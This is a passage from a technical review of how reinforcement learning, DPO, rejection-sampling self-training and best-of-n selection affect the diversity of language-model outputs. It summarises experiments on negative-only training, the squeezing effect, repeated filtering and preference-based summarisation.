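Zhu and colleagues also tracked the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on held-out problems. It dropped quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to the base model's level under negative-only training. Under PPO and GRPO it declined gradually to a level in between, with a slight rebound late in the PPO run. All four runs included a small entropy bonus, so negative-only training had some help in keeping entropy high.

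High entropy can come from varied mistakes as well as varied correct answers. During training, the negative-only model answered correctly less often than the others, and it got all eight rollouts right on fewer problems. Some of its extra entropy may therefore come from its mistakes.

The pass@k results show that correct answers stayed reachable, but *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that such results cannot prove that training preserved the model's range. In the quadratic example, a model that had dropped "Apply" altogether could still have a perfect pass@k score.

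*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) measures variety more directly by using a language model to group solutions by their mathematical approach. Every RLVR-trained model it tested covered fewer approaches than its base model. Training methods designed to protect diversity did not do significantly better than ordinary GRPO, and coverage kept falling as training continued. Zhu and colleagues did not count approaches this way, so it remains unknown whether negative-only training preserves several approaches to a problem or only the model's ability to solve it.

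### A small positive weight

Negative-only training scored slightly below the best method on single attempts, so Zhu and colleagues added a little positive reinforcement back. Their variant, Weighted-REINFORCE, multiplies the positive loss by a weight λ:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{pos}} + L_{\text{neg}}.$$

Setting λ to 1 gives REINFORCE, the classic algorithm that uses raw rewards. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so a correct answer counts a tenth as much as an incorrect one.

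| Number of attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, negative only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| MATH, weighted | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025, negative only | 10.0 | 19.2 | 29.3 | 40.2 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, weighted | 10.6 | 20.0 | 29.7 | 40.5 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the weighted version matched PPO's pass@1, the best of any method, and its coverage at 256 attempts was only 0.2 points below the base model's. On AIME 2025, it had the best or joint-best score at every number of attempts except one. On AMC23, it solved 97.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the base model and negative-only training solved all of them.

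The two losses have the same gradient when it is computed over every possible answer, so changing λ from 1 to 0.1 would then only make each training step smaller. With eight answers per problem, it also reduces the influence of the correct answers that happened to be sampled, which may be why such a small change helps.

### Declines and collapses

Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. They did not see this decline with the weighted version, and they suggest using negative-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

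The weighted version may also be unstable. *NGRPO* (2025) tested the same fixed values, −1 for incorrect answers and 0.1 for correct ones, and found that they can easily make training collapse. The number of fully solved problems fell sharply while incorrect answers surged. A smaller penalty improved stability but reduced exploration.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models for 300 steps. Their baseline was DAPO, a version of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and skips problems on which all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. The results varied a great deal from one model to another:

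- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, the model that Zhu and colleagues used, improved under either half alone, but less than under DAPO. Negative-only training matched DAPO's pass@32 and did not exceed it.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base**, a general model without further tuning, made no steady progress under negative-only training and eventually produced garbled text. Under positive-only training it learned to guess answers without any reasoning.
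- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, got worse under either half alone and improved only when training combined them.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the benefit Zhu and colleagues found applies only to certain models. They argue that the text becomes garbled because the penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones appear. They also measured how many short word sequences in each answer had not appeared earlier in the training run. Negative-only training produced the most new sequences, which they interpret as a sign that the model was discovering new reasoning paths. But garbled text also contains many new word sequences, so this measure cannot distinguish useful exploration from nonsense.

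The two experiments differed in their training settings as well as their models. Zhu and colleagues included a small entropy bonus, which Tang and colleagues left out. The batch sizes also imply that Tang and colleagues made about 16 updates for each round of sampling, compared with four in the original. With more updates per round, the later ones penalise answers sampled from an increasingly outdated version of the model. Some of the failures could therefore come from the training settings.

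A mismatch in computed probabilities may add to the instability. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on negative samples widens this gap, and that giving those samples more weight widens it further.

They nevertheless found that training on both correct and incorrect answers worked well when the incorrect ones had more weight. Among the ratios they tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving correct answers half the weight of incorrect ones produced the best validation results. Weighted-REINFORCE also beat GRPO on all three models, including the two on which negative-only training had failed, by 2.0 to 2.8 points of average accuracy over five benchmarks. The case for giving penalties more weight than rewards is therefore stronger than the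 case for removing rewards.

### Other tasks and model families

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, including all three of Tang and colleagues' models. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as well as Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model on mathematics and, separately, on SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles that both models almost always failed before training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

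| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| DAPO | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Positive only | 70.3 | 35.7 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Negative only | 68.7 | 36.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Negative-only training worked on mathematics and failed completely on the puzzles. Wu and colleagues attribute this to "model-task alignment", meaning that the method helps only when the model can already solve many of the problems given enough attempts. This fits how the update works, because penalising a wrong answer moves its probability to other answers according to how likely they already were. That helps if good answers are among the likelier alternatives. When 98 or 99 answers in a hundred are wrong, most of the probability moves to other wrong answers.

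The Llama results on mathematics fit Wu and colleagues' account less well. They class Llama on mathematics as weakly aligned and report no noticeable gain from negative-only training in such cases. Yet negative-only training raised the MATH500 score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for DAPO and a smaller gain for positive-only training. On AMC23, it achieved almost all of DAPO's gain. A model's initial success rate on a task may matter more than whether it belongs to the Qwen family.

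Like Zhu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that negative-only training slowed the loss of entropy in Qwen. Entropy also stayed higher on the logic puzzles, where accuracy did not improve. They measured accuracy after training but not pass@k, so their experiment does not establish whether Llama kept its coverage. The central result, a higher pass@1 with no loss at 256 attempts, does not yet appear to have been replicated outside the Qwen family.

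*EAPO* (2026) extends the comparison to open-ended question answering, though again with a Qwen model, Qwen3-8B. A language model judge scored positive-only training at 0.783 and negative-only training at 0.544. Negative-only training did best on measures of relevance and word overlap with a reference answer. *EAPO* interprets the lower overlap under positive-only training as a sign of narrowing, but overlap measures resemblance to one good answer, so a varied set of good answers could score poorly.

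Penalties may also be less precise than rewards, because a wrong solution to a mathematics problem usually contains many correct steps, and the penalty applies to those too. *ResRL* (2026) argues that this overlap limits how much negative training can raise pass@1. It therefore penalises mainly the part of a wrong answer's internal representation that correct answers do not share.

### The squeezing effect

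In the quadratic example, the penalty fell on the most likely token. Penalising unlikely tokens has a different effect, which *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls the squeezing effect. Most of the probability the penalty removes goes to the output that was already most likely, and most of the other outputs lose probability too.

The earlier formula gives the average effect of a token, so it includes the factor π_y for how often the model samples it. When a token y is penalised, the full update lowers its logit by 1 − π_y and raises the logit of every other token v by π_v. The table shows the result for the same example, again with a step size of 1.

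| | Before | Penalise "Divide" (0.50) | Penalise "Other" (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide (wrong) | 0.500 | 0.324 | 0.579 |
| Factor | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.285 |
| Apply | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.122 |
| Other | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Penalising "Divide" makes every alternative more likely. Penalising the unlikely token lowers its probability by only 0.036 but raises that of "Divide" by 0.079, and the rest of that gain comes from "Factor" and "Apply". If training penalised a rare mistake, the more common mistake would become more likely and both correct methods less likely.

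For small steps, a token v other than the penalised one gains probability only if

$$\pi_v > \sum_{u\neq y}\pi_u^2 - \pi_y(1-\pi_y).$$

When the penalty falls on "Divide", the right-hand side is negative, so every other token gains probability. When it falls on the 0.05 token, the right-hand side is 0.315, so only "Divide" is above it and gains. This threshold rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated, so squeezing makes further squeezing more likely. Ren and Sutherland state that, in a simple classifier with a softmax output, the penalised output is guaranteed to lose probability and the most likely of the others is guaranteed to gain it. They describe the losses among the remaining outputs as a general trend.

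*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportional rule as Zhu and colleagues but treats it as a threat to diversity, because the most likely alternative always gets the largest increase. Both readings are correct, since penalising a dominant wrong token spreads probability over the alternatives, while penalising an unlikely one concentrates it on the most likely token.

Reinforcement learning is partly protected from the squeezing effect because the model rarely samples unlikely tokens, so training rarely penalises them. But a long answer usually contains a few unlikely tokens, and training penalises them if the answer fails. *SPS* (2026) reports that the squeezing effect does arise in reinforcement learning and gradually reduces diversity. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that negative updates reinforce likely tokens whether or not they are correct. A correct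 but improbable answer may therefore gain no probability when training penalises a wrong one.

Tang and colleagues' experiments with individual tokens support this account. The model's entropy rose when they increased the penalty on the most probable tokens in incorrect answers, and fell when they increased it on the least probable ones. The pattern was reversed for rewards, where entropy rose when the extra reward went to improbable tokens in correct answers.

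The paper's method, A3PO, uses both findings. It starts by doubling the weight of the least probable fifth of tokens in correct answers and the most probable fifth in incorrect ones, and gradually removes the extra weight over the first 200 steps. A3PO scored 2.5 to 3.4 points higher than Weighted-REINFORCE on average across the five benchmarks. These scores measure average accuracy, so they don't show that A3PO preserved more kinds of correct answer, although its entropy stayed above DAPO's.

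### Penalties in preference optimisation

The squeezing effect matters more in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model. DPO trains directly on pairs of answers, one that people preferred (y⁺) and one that they rejected (y⁻). If p is the reference model from which training starts, the loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{p(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{p(y^-)}\right),$$

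where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss still falls.

In the usual off-policy form of DPO, the pairs of answers come from a fixed dataset written by people or other models. The model being trained may assign both answers very low probability, yet training penalises the rejected one on every pass through the data. In reinforcement learning, such answers are rarely penalised because the model rarely samples them.

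Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. They tracked the model's log-probability for the preferred and rejected answers, for paraphrases of both and for several other kinds of text. Nearly all of them became less likely during DPO, including the preferred answers. To find where the probability had gone, they looked at the model's most likely token at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers by less, from −130 to −90.

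These most likely tokens may not form a good or even coherent answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. They measured the probabilities of particular texts and did not count how many different answers the models produced.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely at first, so DPO then penalises answers the model might give. The other responses then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, the model prepared this way lost slightly more often than it won against one prepared normally. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons when ChatGPT was the judge and 60% when Claude was.

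Another option is to weaken the penalty itself. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, traces the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. DPO reduces its updates on pairs that the model already separates well, but often not by enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that weakening the penalty on rejected answers markedly reduces squeezing.

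Removing the penalty entirely could also have drawbacks. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the two halves of DPO separately and found that the positive half causes most of the change early in training. The negative half becomes influential later, mainly on inputs unlike the training data, and may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

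## What happens when selected outputs become training data?

Drawing several answers to every question is expensive, so developers often train the model to produce the selected answers directly. The trained model can then write the next batch. Each round of this loop has four steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A verifier or reward model scores them.
3. The developer keeps either every answer that passes or only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
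4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the answers kept.

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, an early version for reasoning problems. The model writes one answer per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, and STaR keeps the answer if it is correct. When the model fails a problem, it is given the correct answer and prompted to write reasoning that leads to it. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues formalised rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which randomly samples several answers per problem instead of one.

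Dong and colleagues published RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) the same year. It samples n answers to each prompt and keeps those with the highest reward. With a pass/fail reward it normally keeps every correct answer, and with a graded reward it keeps the single best one. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that RAFT also differs from STaR because it continues training the current model, while STaR goes back to the original pre-trained model in every round.

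*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution. It repeats the process with a moving anchor, which is the model whose best-of-n outputs serve as the target and which is also updated during training. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes this anchor as a running average of the successive models.

### Repeating a filter and repeating best-of-n

Suppose that training reproduces the selected distribution exactly. After one round of filtering, the model follows the filtered target g and never produces an unacceptable output. The acceptance rate in the next round is therefore 1, and filtering again gives

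$$\frac{g(y)\,v(y)}{1} = g(y).$$

Further rounds change nothing. Best-of-n, by contrast, gets stricter every time. If F(y) is the probability that one output of the base model scores no higher than y, the same probability after one round is F(y)ⁿ. The next round takes the best of n outputs from this new distribution, which gives

$$\left(F(y)^n\right)^n = F(y)^{n^2}.$$

Two rounds of best-of-n are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-n², and k rounds are equivalent to one round with nᵏ draws. The table compares the two loops. It takes B's share from the five-answer example and calculates the divergence with the earlier formula.

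| Rounds | B's share, filter | B's share, best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Best-of-n divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8% | 68.4% | best-of-4 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 27.8% | 99.0% | best-of-16 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 27.8% | over 99.99% | best-of-64 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 27.8% | over 99.99% | best-of-1,024 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 27.8% | over 99.99% | best-of-1,048,576 | 12.86 |

Ten rounds of best-of-4 use only 40 draws per prompt, plus the training, to reach a degree of selection that would take over a million draws in a single round. Errors in the reward model compound just as quickly. In the earlier case of a reward model that overrates one output in 1,000, the share of these outputs rises from 0.4% after one round to 64% after five.

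These figures assume a fixed reward model, continuous scores and perfect imitation of the selected distribution. When scores tie, as in the five-answer example, the divergence stops growing much earlier. Perfect imitation would require far more than a few samples per prompt.

Filtering by rank compounds in the same way. Keeping the top quarter of outputs in each of ten rounds leaves only the top 1/1,048,576 of the original distribution. Filtering by a fixed score threshold does not compound, because any output that passes once will pass again.

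*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a softer kind of selection, in which a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. When K is very large, each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r) and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds, the result matches the ideal solution of RLHF with β = 1/t. In the five-answer example, B would have 37% of the probability after two rounds (β = 0.5) and 99.7% after 50 (β = 0.02).

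Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, provided that the original model gives those outputs some probability. With graded rewards, only B remains. If rewards are pass/fail, every acceptable output gets the highest reward, so the loop converges to the filtered target and keeps the acceptable outputs in their original proportions.

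### What finite samples do to an exact filter

In practice, each round trains on a limited number of samples. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1% of the accepted outputs and each round uses 100 of them. The probability that none of the 100 is of this kind is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the model then reproduces the proportions in its training samples exactly, it never gives that kind of answer again.

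The average loss is easiest to calculate with Gini–Simpson diversity, the probability that two random outputs are of different kinds:

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

Suppose a model has just been refitted to N samples, and draw two outputs from it. With probability 1/N, both correspond to the same training sample and so are of the same kind. Otherwise they correspond to two different samples, which were independent draws from the previous model and differ in kind with probability D. The expected diversity after one more round is therefore

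$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)D_t.$$

After 50 rounds, expected diversity falls to 0.5% of its starting value with 10 samples per round, about 61% with 100, and 95% with 1,000.

This process, which population geneticists call genetic drift, continues until only one kind of answer is left. The expected share of each kind stays constant, so starting from the filtered target in the five-answer example, A has a 44% chance of being the last one left and D has an 11% chance. If a thousand prompts all started with these proportions, each would end up with only one kind of answer, but all four acceptable answers would still be common across the whole set.

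A real model loses diversity less automatically. It uses the same weights for every prompt, so a method missing from the samples for one problem may survive because it appears in the samples for another. Each training step also moves the model only part of the way towards the new samples.

However, smaller steps do not necessarily prevent the final collapse. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. In one version, good options earn a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, so only accepted samples change the model, as in RAFT. The paper proves that, with small enough steps and no KL penalty, one good option ends up with all the probability.

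### When repeated filtering favours some correct answers

A second round of filtering has no effect in the ideal case because the model no longer fails. In practice, trained models still fail, and some methods fail more often than others. Suppose a model uses factoring and the quadratic formula equally often to solve quadratic equations, and gets 90% of its factoring attempts right but only 50% of its formula attempts. Filtering makes factoring 1.8 times as common as the formula among the accepted answers.

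If training changes how often the model chooses each method but not how well it carries them out, each further round multiplies the odds of factoring over the formula by 1.8 again. After ten rounds, factoring is about 357 times as common as the formula. Repeated filtering and training therefore select the most reliable method, even though the filter treats all correct answers the same.

A verifier's random errors also compound. If it accepts one correct answer 95% of the time and another, in an unusual format, 80% of the time, ten rounds of filtering and training multiply the odds of the first answer relative to the second by 5.6.

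*Mind the Gap* (2024) tested how the quality of the verifier affects the loop, using Qwen-1.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the true answers determined which solutions to keep, pass@k did not decline over the rounds. When the verifier was a larger but imperfect model, pass@k declined at higher k. The paper attributes the decline to the model concentrating, on some questions, on wrong answers that the verifier had accepted.

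The encouraging result with true answers concerns only coverage. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) measured the variety of solutions directly and found that it fell steadily over rounds of self-training. Solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and logic, among both correct and incorrect answers. This happened with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, though DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning.

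### RAFT compared with reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with several reinforcement learning algorithms on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems from a collection of about 860,000. Each round used 1,024 prompts, with four answers per prompt for RAFT and GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks, with 16 answers per test problem.

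| Training | Qwen (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ is an improved version of RAFT. It corrects for changes in the model since the answers were generated, and it uses clipping, which stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by a set proportion. Although RAFT++ learns only from correct answers, it came within a point of GRPO on both models.

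The two methods differed more during training. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and then fell behind GRPO. Its entropy dropped much more quickly on both models, which Xiong and colleagues believe left it with too little exploration to keep improving. A model is expected to lose some entropy as it stops making mistakes, but GRPO kept more entropy even though it ended up more accurate.

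Another test on Llama supports Xiong and colleagues' explanation. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% let unlikely tokens gain more probability. This kept entropy steadier, and RAFT++ performed better late in training. But they did not measure pass@k or the number of distinct solutions.

They also tested which prompts to train on. REINFORCE, with rewards of +1 and −1, gives only penalties on a prompt where all four answers are wrong. Discarding these prompts greatly improved training reward on Llama. Discarding only the prompts with four correct answers helped little. Reinforce-Rej, which is REINFORCE with both kinds of prompt discarded, had steadier entropy and a slightly higher reward.

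GRPO already makes no update on either kind of prompt, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over REINFORCE to this. The rule also reduces training on hard problems, because a problem that the model solves 10% of the time is skipped in 66% of rounds.

### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Diversity can fall even when a model is trained on a fixed dataset that it didn't generate. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a dataset of rephrased mathematics problems with solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving throughout training, while pass@4 and pass@32 tended to peak much earlier.

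Gemma's solutions to GSM8K problems became less varied. Smaller shares of their final answers and sequences of arithmetic operations were distinct, and their embeddings were more similar. The model was settling on a single line of reasoning for each problem. Dang and colleagues suggest that this is a form of overfitting, in which the model becomes much more confident than its accuracy justifies.

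They attribute the fall in pass@k to how success is spread across problems. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves one and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with two attempts per problem the first model's score rises to 75% and the second's stays at 50%. Longer fine-tuning made the models more like the second one.

Their remedy is to average the weights of two versions of the model:

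$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{late}}.$$

The early version comes from the end of the first pass through the data. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one. On the MATH500 benchmark, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the late version when a majority vote or a reward model chose among several answers. Raising the sampling temperature of the late version also increased pass@k, but never to the averaged model's level. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data.

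The effect was weaker in a larger model. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 114,000 questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on competition problems. Pass@k improved more slowly as training went on but did not fall, and averaging still raised both scores. They did not try averaging between rounds of a self-training loop.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that training causes diversity to collapse. It compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models, allowing one, five or ten attempts per problem, and found no consistent decline in pass@k. This counts against claims that the loss is universal, but the paper did not test supervised fine-tuning. Ten attempts may also be too few to detect a decline, since the base models in the Lean and MATH experiments described earlier overtook the GRPO-trained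 models only at about 16 attempts.

### Curated loops and fresh data

A self-training loop can also arise without anyone planning it. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request and lets the user choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of such chosen pictures, and developers can use it to train later models.

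They simulated this process with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, a simulated user kept 2,500 of them, and the model trained on those. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up generating almost only aeroplanes.

In another run, the reward was an image classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward model for text could likewise favour one style or viewpoint simply because it recognises quality more easily in that style or viewpoint.

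When real images made up two-thirds of the training data in every round, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. If a share s of each round's data comes from the original distribution and the model imitates the mixture exactly, no output's probability can fall below s times its original value. A class that made up 10% of the real images could therefore not fall below 6.7%.

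The same bound would apply to a language model trained partly on fresh samples from its base model. If those samples had passed the filter and made up a fifth of the data, answer D in the five-answer example would keep at least 2.2% of the probability. If the samples were unfiltered, the harmful answer H would also remain.

Adding real data may not be enough to protect a model if someone manipulates which outputs are selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount did not protect an image model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers users whose tastes change in response to the model's outputs. It identifies loss of diversity as one risk and proposes a method for choosing the reference data and how much of it to mix in.

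### Choosing training data for variety

Developers can also make the training samples more varied before filtering them. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) asked a model to propose several approaches to a problem and then write a solution using each one. One method, Verbalized Sampling (VS), has the model list approaches with estimated probabilities. The other, GROOT, has it write a decision tree and then follows different branches. The trained model sees the original problem without the suggested approach.

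The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competitive programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, ordinary sampling found a correct program for 42 of the 1,833 training problems, and GROOT found one for 155. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training. The last column averages the results on two benchmarks from outside the training dataset.

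| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | Other benchmarks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.6 | 21.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 ordinary samples, correct | 0.7 | 4.9 | 19.8 | 5.2 |
| 64 ordinary samples at high temperature, correct | 1.5 | 7.4 | 23.0 | 7.9 |
| 4 GROOT samples, correct | 3.5 | 14.1 | 30.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 GROOT samples, incorrect | 3.1 | 11.8 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| 4 VS samples, correct | 4.1 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 17.5 |
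| 4 VS samples, incorrect | 3.3 | 12.5 | 29.1 | 14.8 |

Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning with four samples raised pass@1 but lowered pass@64, a common sign of reduced diversity. Both diverse methods, GROOT and VS, improved every score. They also outperformed training on ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter model. In that comparison, which allowed longer answers, pass@64 on the other benchmarks was 20.1% for GROOT, 22.8% for VS and 13.4% for training on the larger model's samples.

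Models trained on varied but incorrect programs did better than models trained on correct ordinary ones. Gurung and colleagues conclude that variety can matter more than correctness, but the amount of data may explain part of the difference, because failures on such hard problems greatly outnumber successes. In a second task, planning the next part of a story, they cut the number of poor plans to match the number of good ones. Models trained on GROOT's worst plans then produced a good plan within eight attempts on 7.5% of test passages, compared with 6.8% for models trained on good ordinary plans and 10.6% for models trained on good GROOT plans.

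Testing on problems that the original model nearly always failed also favours any model that behaves differently from it. *DIVE* (2025) measured the variety of outputs directly. Selecting self-training data for diversity gave more varied outputs than standard self-training on all six measures, and the gap widened with each round.

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested a filter that looks only at the text. For each position i in a document of n words, it finds the length Λ_i of the shortest sequence starting there that has not appeared earlier. Repetitive text has long matches and therefore a low score on

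$$\hat H_K = \frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_i \Lambda_i},$$

which estimates the entropy per word. In each of six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. One chain of models used a random 40, another used the 40 with the highest value of this score, and a third used the 40 for which the model's own next-token entropy was highest.

After six rounds, documents from the chain filtered by text score had 42% more distinct three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition than documents from the random chain. Filtering by the model's own entropy did not significantly improve these measures. After one round of fine-tuning, that entropy was almost the same for every document, so it gave little basis for choosing between them.

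The experiment was small, with one chain per condition and 40 training documents per round. Mitchell's statistical tests compare the 80 final documents from each chain, so they account for variation between documents but not for any variation between repeated runs of the chain. The text filter also did better in a repetition with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It did not improve scores on three tests of general ability. The filter rewards variety within each document, so 80 copies of one richly worded essay would all score well.

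## How much diversity do best-of-n and preference training lose in open-ended text?

Summaries, stories and advice can't be checked against an answer key, so developers usually rely on human preferences to improve them. A reward model trained on those preferences ranks acceptable answers against one another, whereas a verifier in mathematics gives all correct answers the same score. The theory in the earlier sections therefore predicts that models will lose more diversity in open-ended text than in mathematics.

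### Summaries of one post and of many posts

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n and RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons of summaries. For best-of-16, they sampled from the fine-tuned model, and for RLHF, they trained it further using PPO against the same kind of reward model, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 beat the reference summaries most often, followed by PPO and then the fine-tuned model alone.

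They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured diversity with three scores. The first counts distinct n-grams, corrected for length. The second is the average distance between embeddings. The third, NLI (natural language inference) diversity, rises when a classifier labels summaries as contradicting each other and falls when it labels one as implying another.

PPO's summaries of a single post varied much less than the fine-tuned model's in wording and embedding distance, but the NLI score hardly differed. Kirk and colleagues repeated the work with five OPT models, using best-of-64 instead of best-of-16. The table gives the results for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters.

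| | Fine-tuned | PPO | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same post, wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | – |
| Same post, embeddings | 0.45 | 0.06 | – |
| Same post, NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | – |
| Different posts, wording | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Different posts, embeddings | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Different posts, NLI | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The 16 PPO summaries of a post must have been close to copies of each other, given their wording score of 0.07. Across posts, the three methods were almost equally diverse in the largest OPT model, but PPO reduced diversity somewhat in smaller OPT models and in LLaMA. At 1.3 billion parameters, for example, PPO's embedding score was 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the fine-tuned model and 0.71 for best-of-64. Kirk and colleagues regard this as evidence that RLHF draws a model towards one style whatever the prompt, but the effect is small.

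The table has no same-post scores for best-of-n, and the LLaMA comparison of summaries of the same post also omits it. The scores across posts don't measure how much summaries of the same post vary, because they use only one summary per post, so a procedure that always returned the same summary of a given post could still score high.

How much best-of-n narrows the answers to one prompt depends on which differences between answers affect the reward. Suppose a model writes two kinds of summary equally often, one stressing the cause of a quarrel and the other its outcome, and the scores within each kind follow a bell curve with the same spread. If both kinds have the same average score, best-of-16 keeps the split at 50/50, although it still favors some wordings over others. If one kind's average is half a standard deviation higher, its share rises to 71%, and a gap of one standard deviation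 raises it to 86%. In the five-answer example, best-of-16 returned B 99% of the time because every B outscored every other answer. Real scores overlap more, so the loss of distinct kinds is probably smaller.

Kirk and colleagues also varied the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1. As the penalty increased, the summaries of each post became less varied and generally worse. A stronger penalty should restore diversity, because it moves the ideal solution back towards the fine-tuned model, and in the Lean experiment described earlier a strong penalty did preserve coverage. The summarisation result suggests that these runs did not reach their ideal solutions, and that the size of the penalty is an unreliable way to control diversity in practice.

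The large losses were also found only in short texts. In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, work poorly on longer answers.

### Why a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

People often disagree about which of two acceptable answers is better. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate how RLHF and DPO treat this disagreement.

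Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

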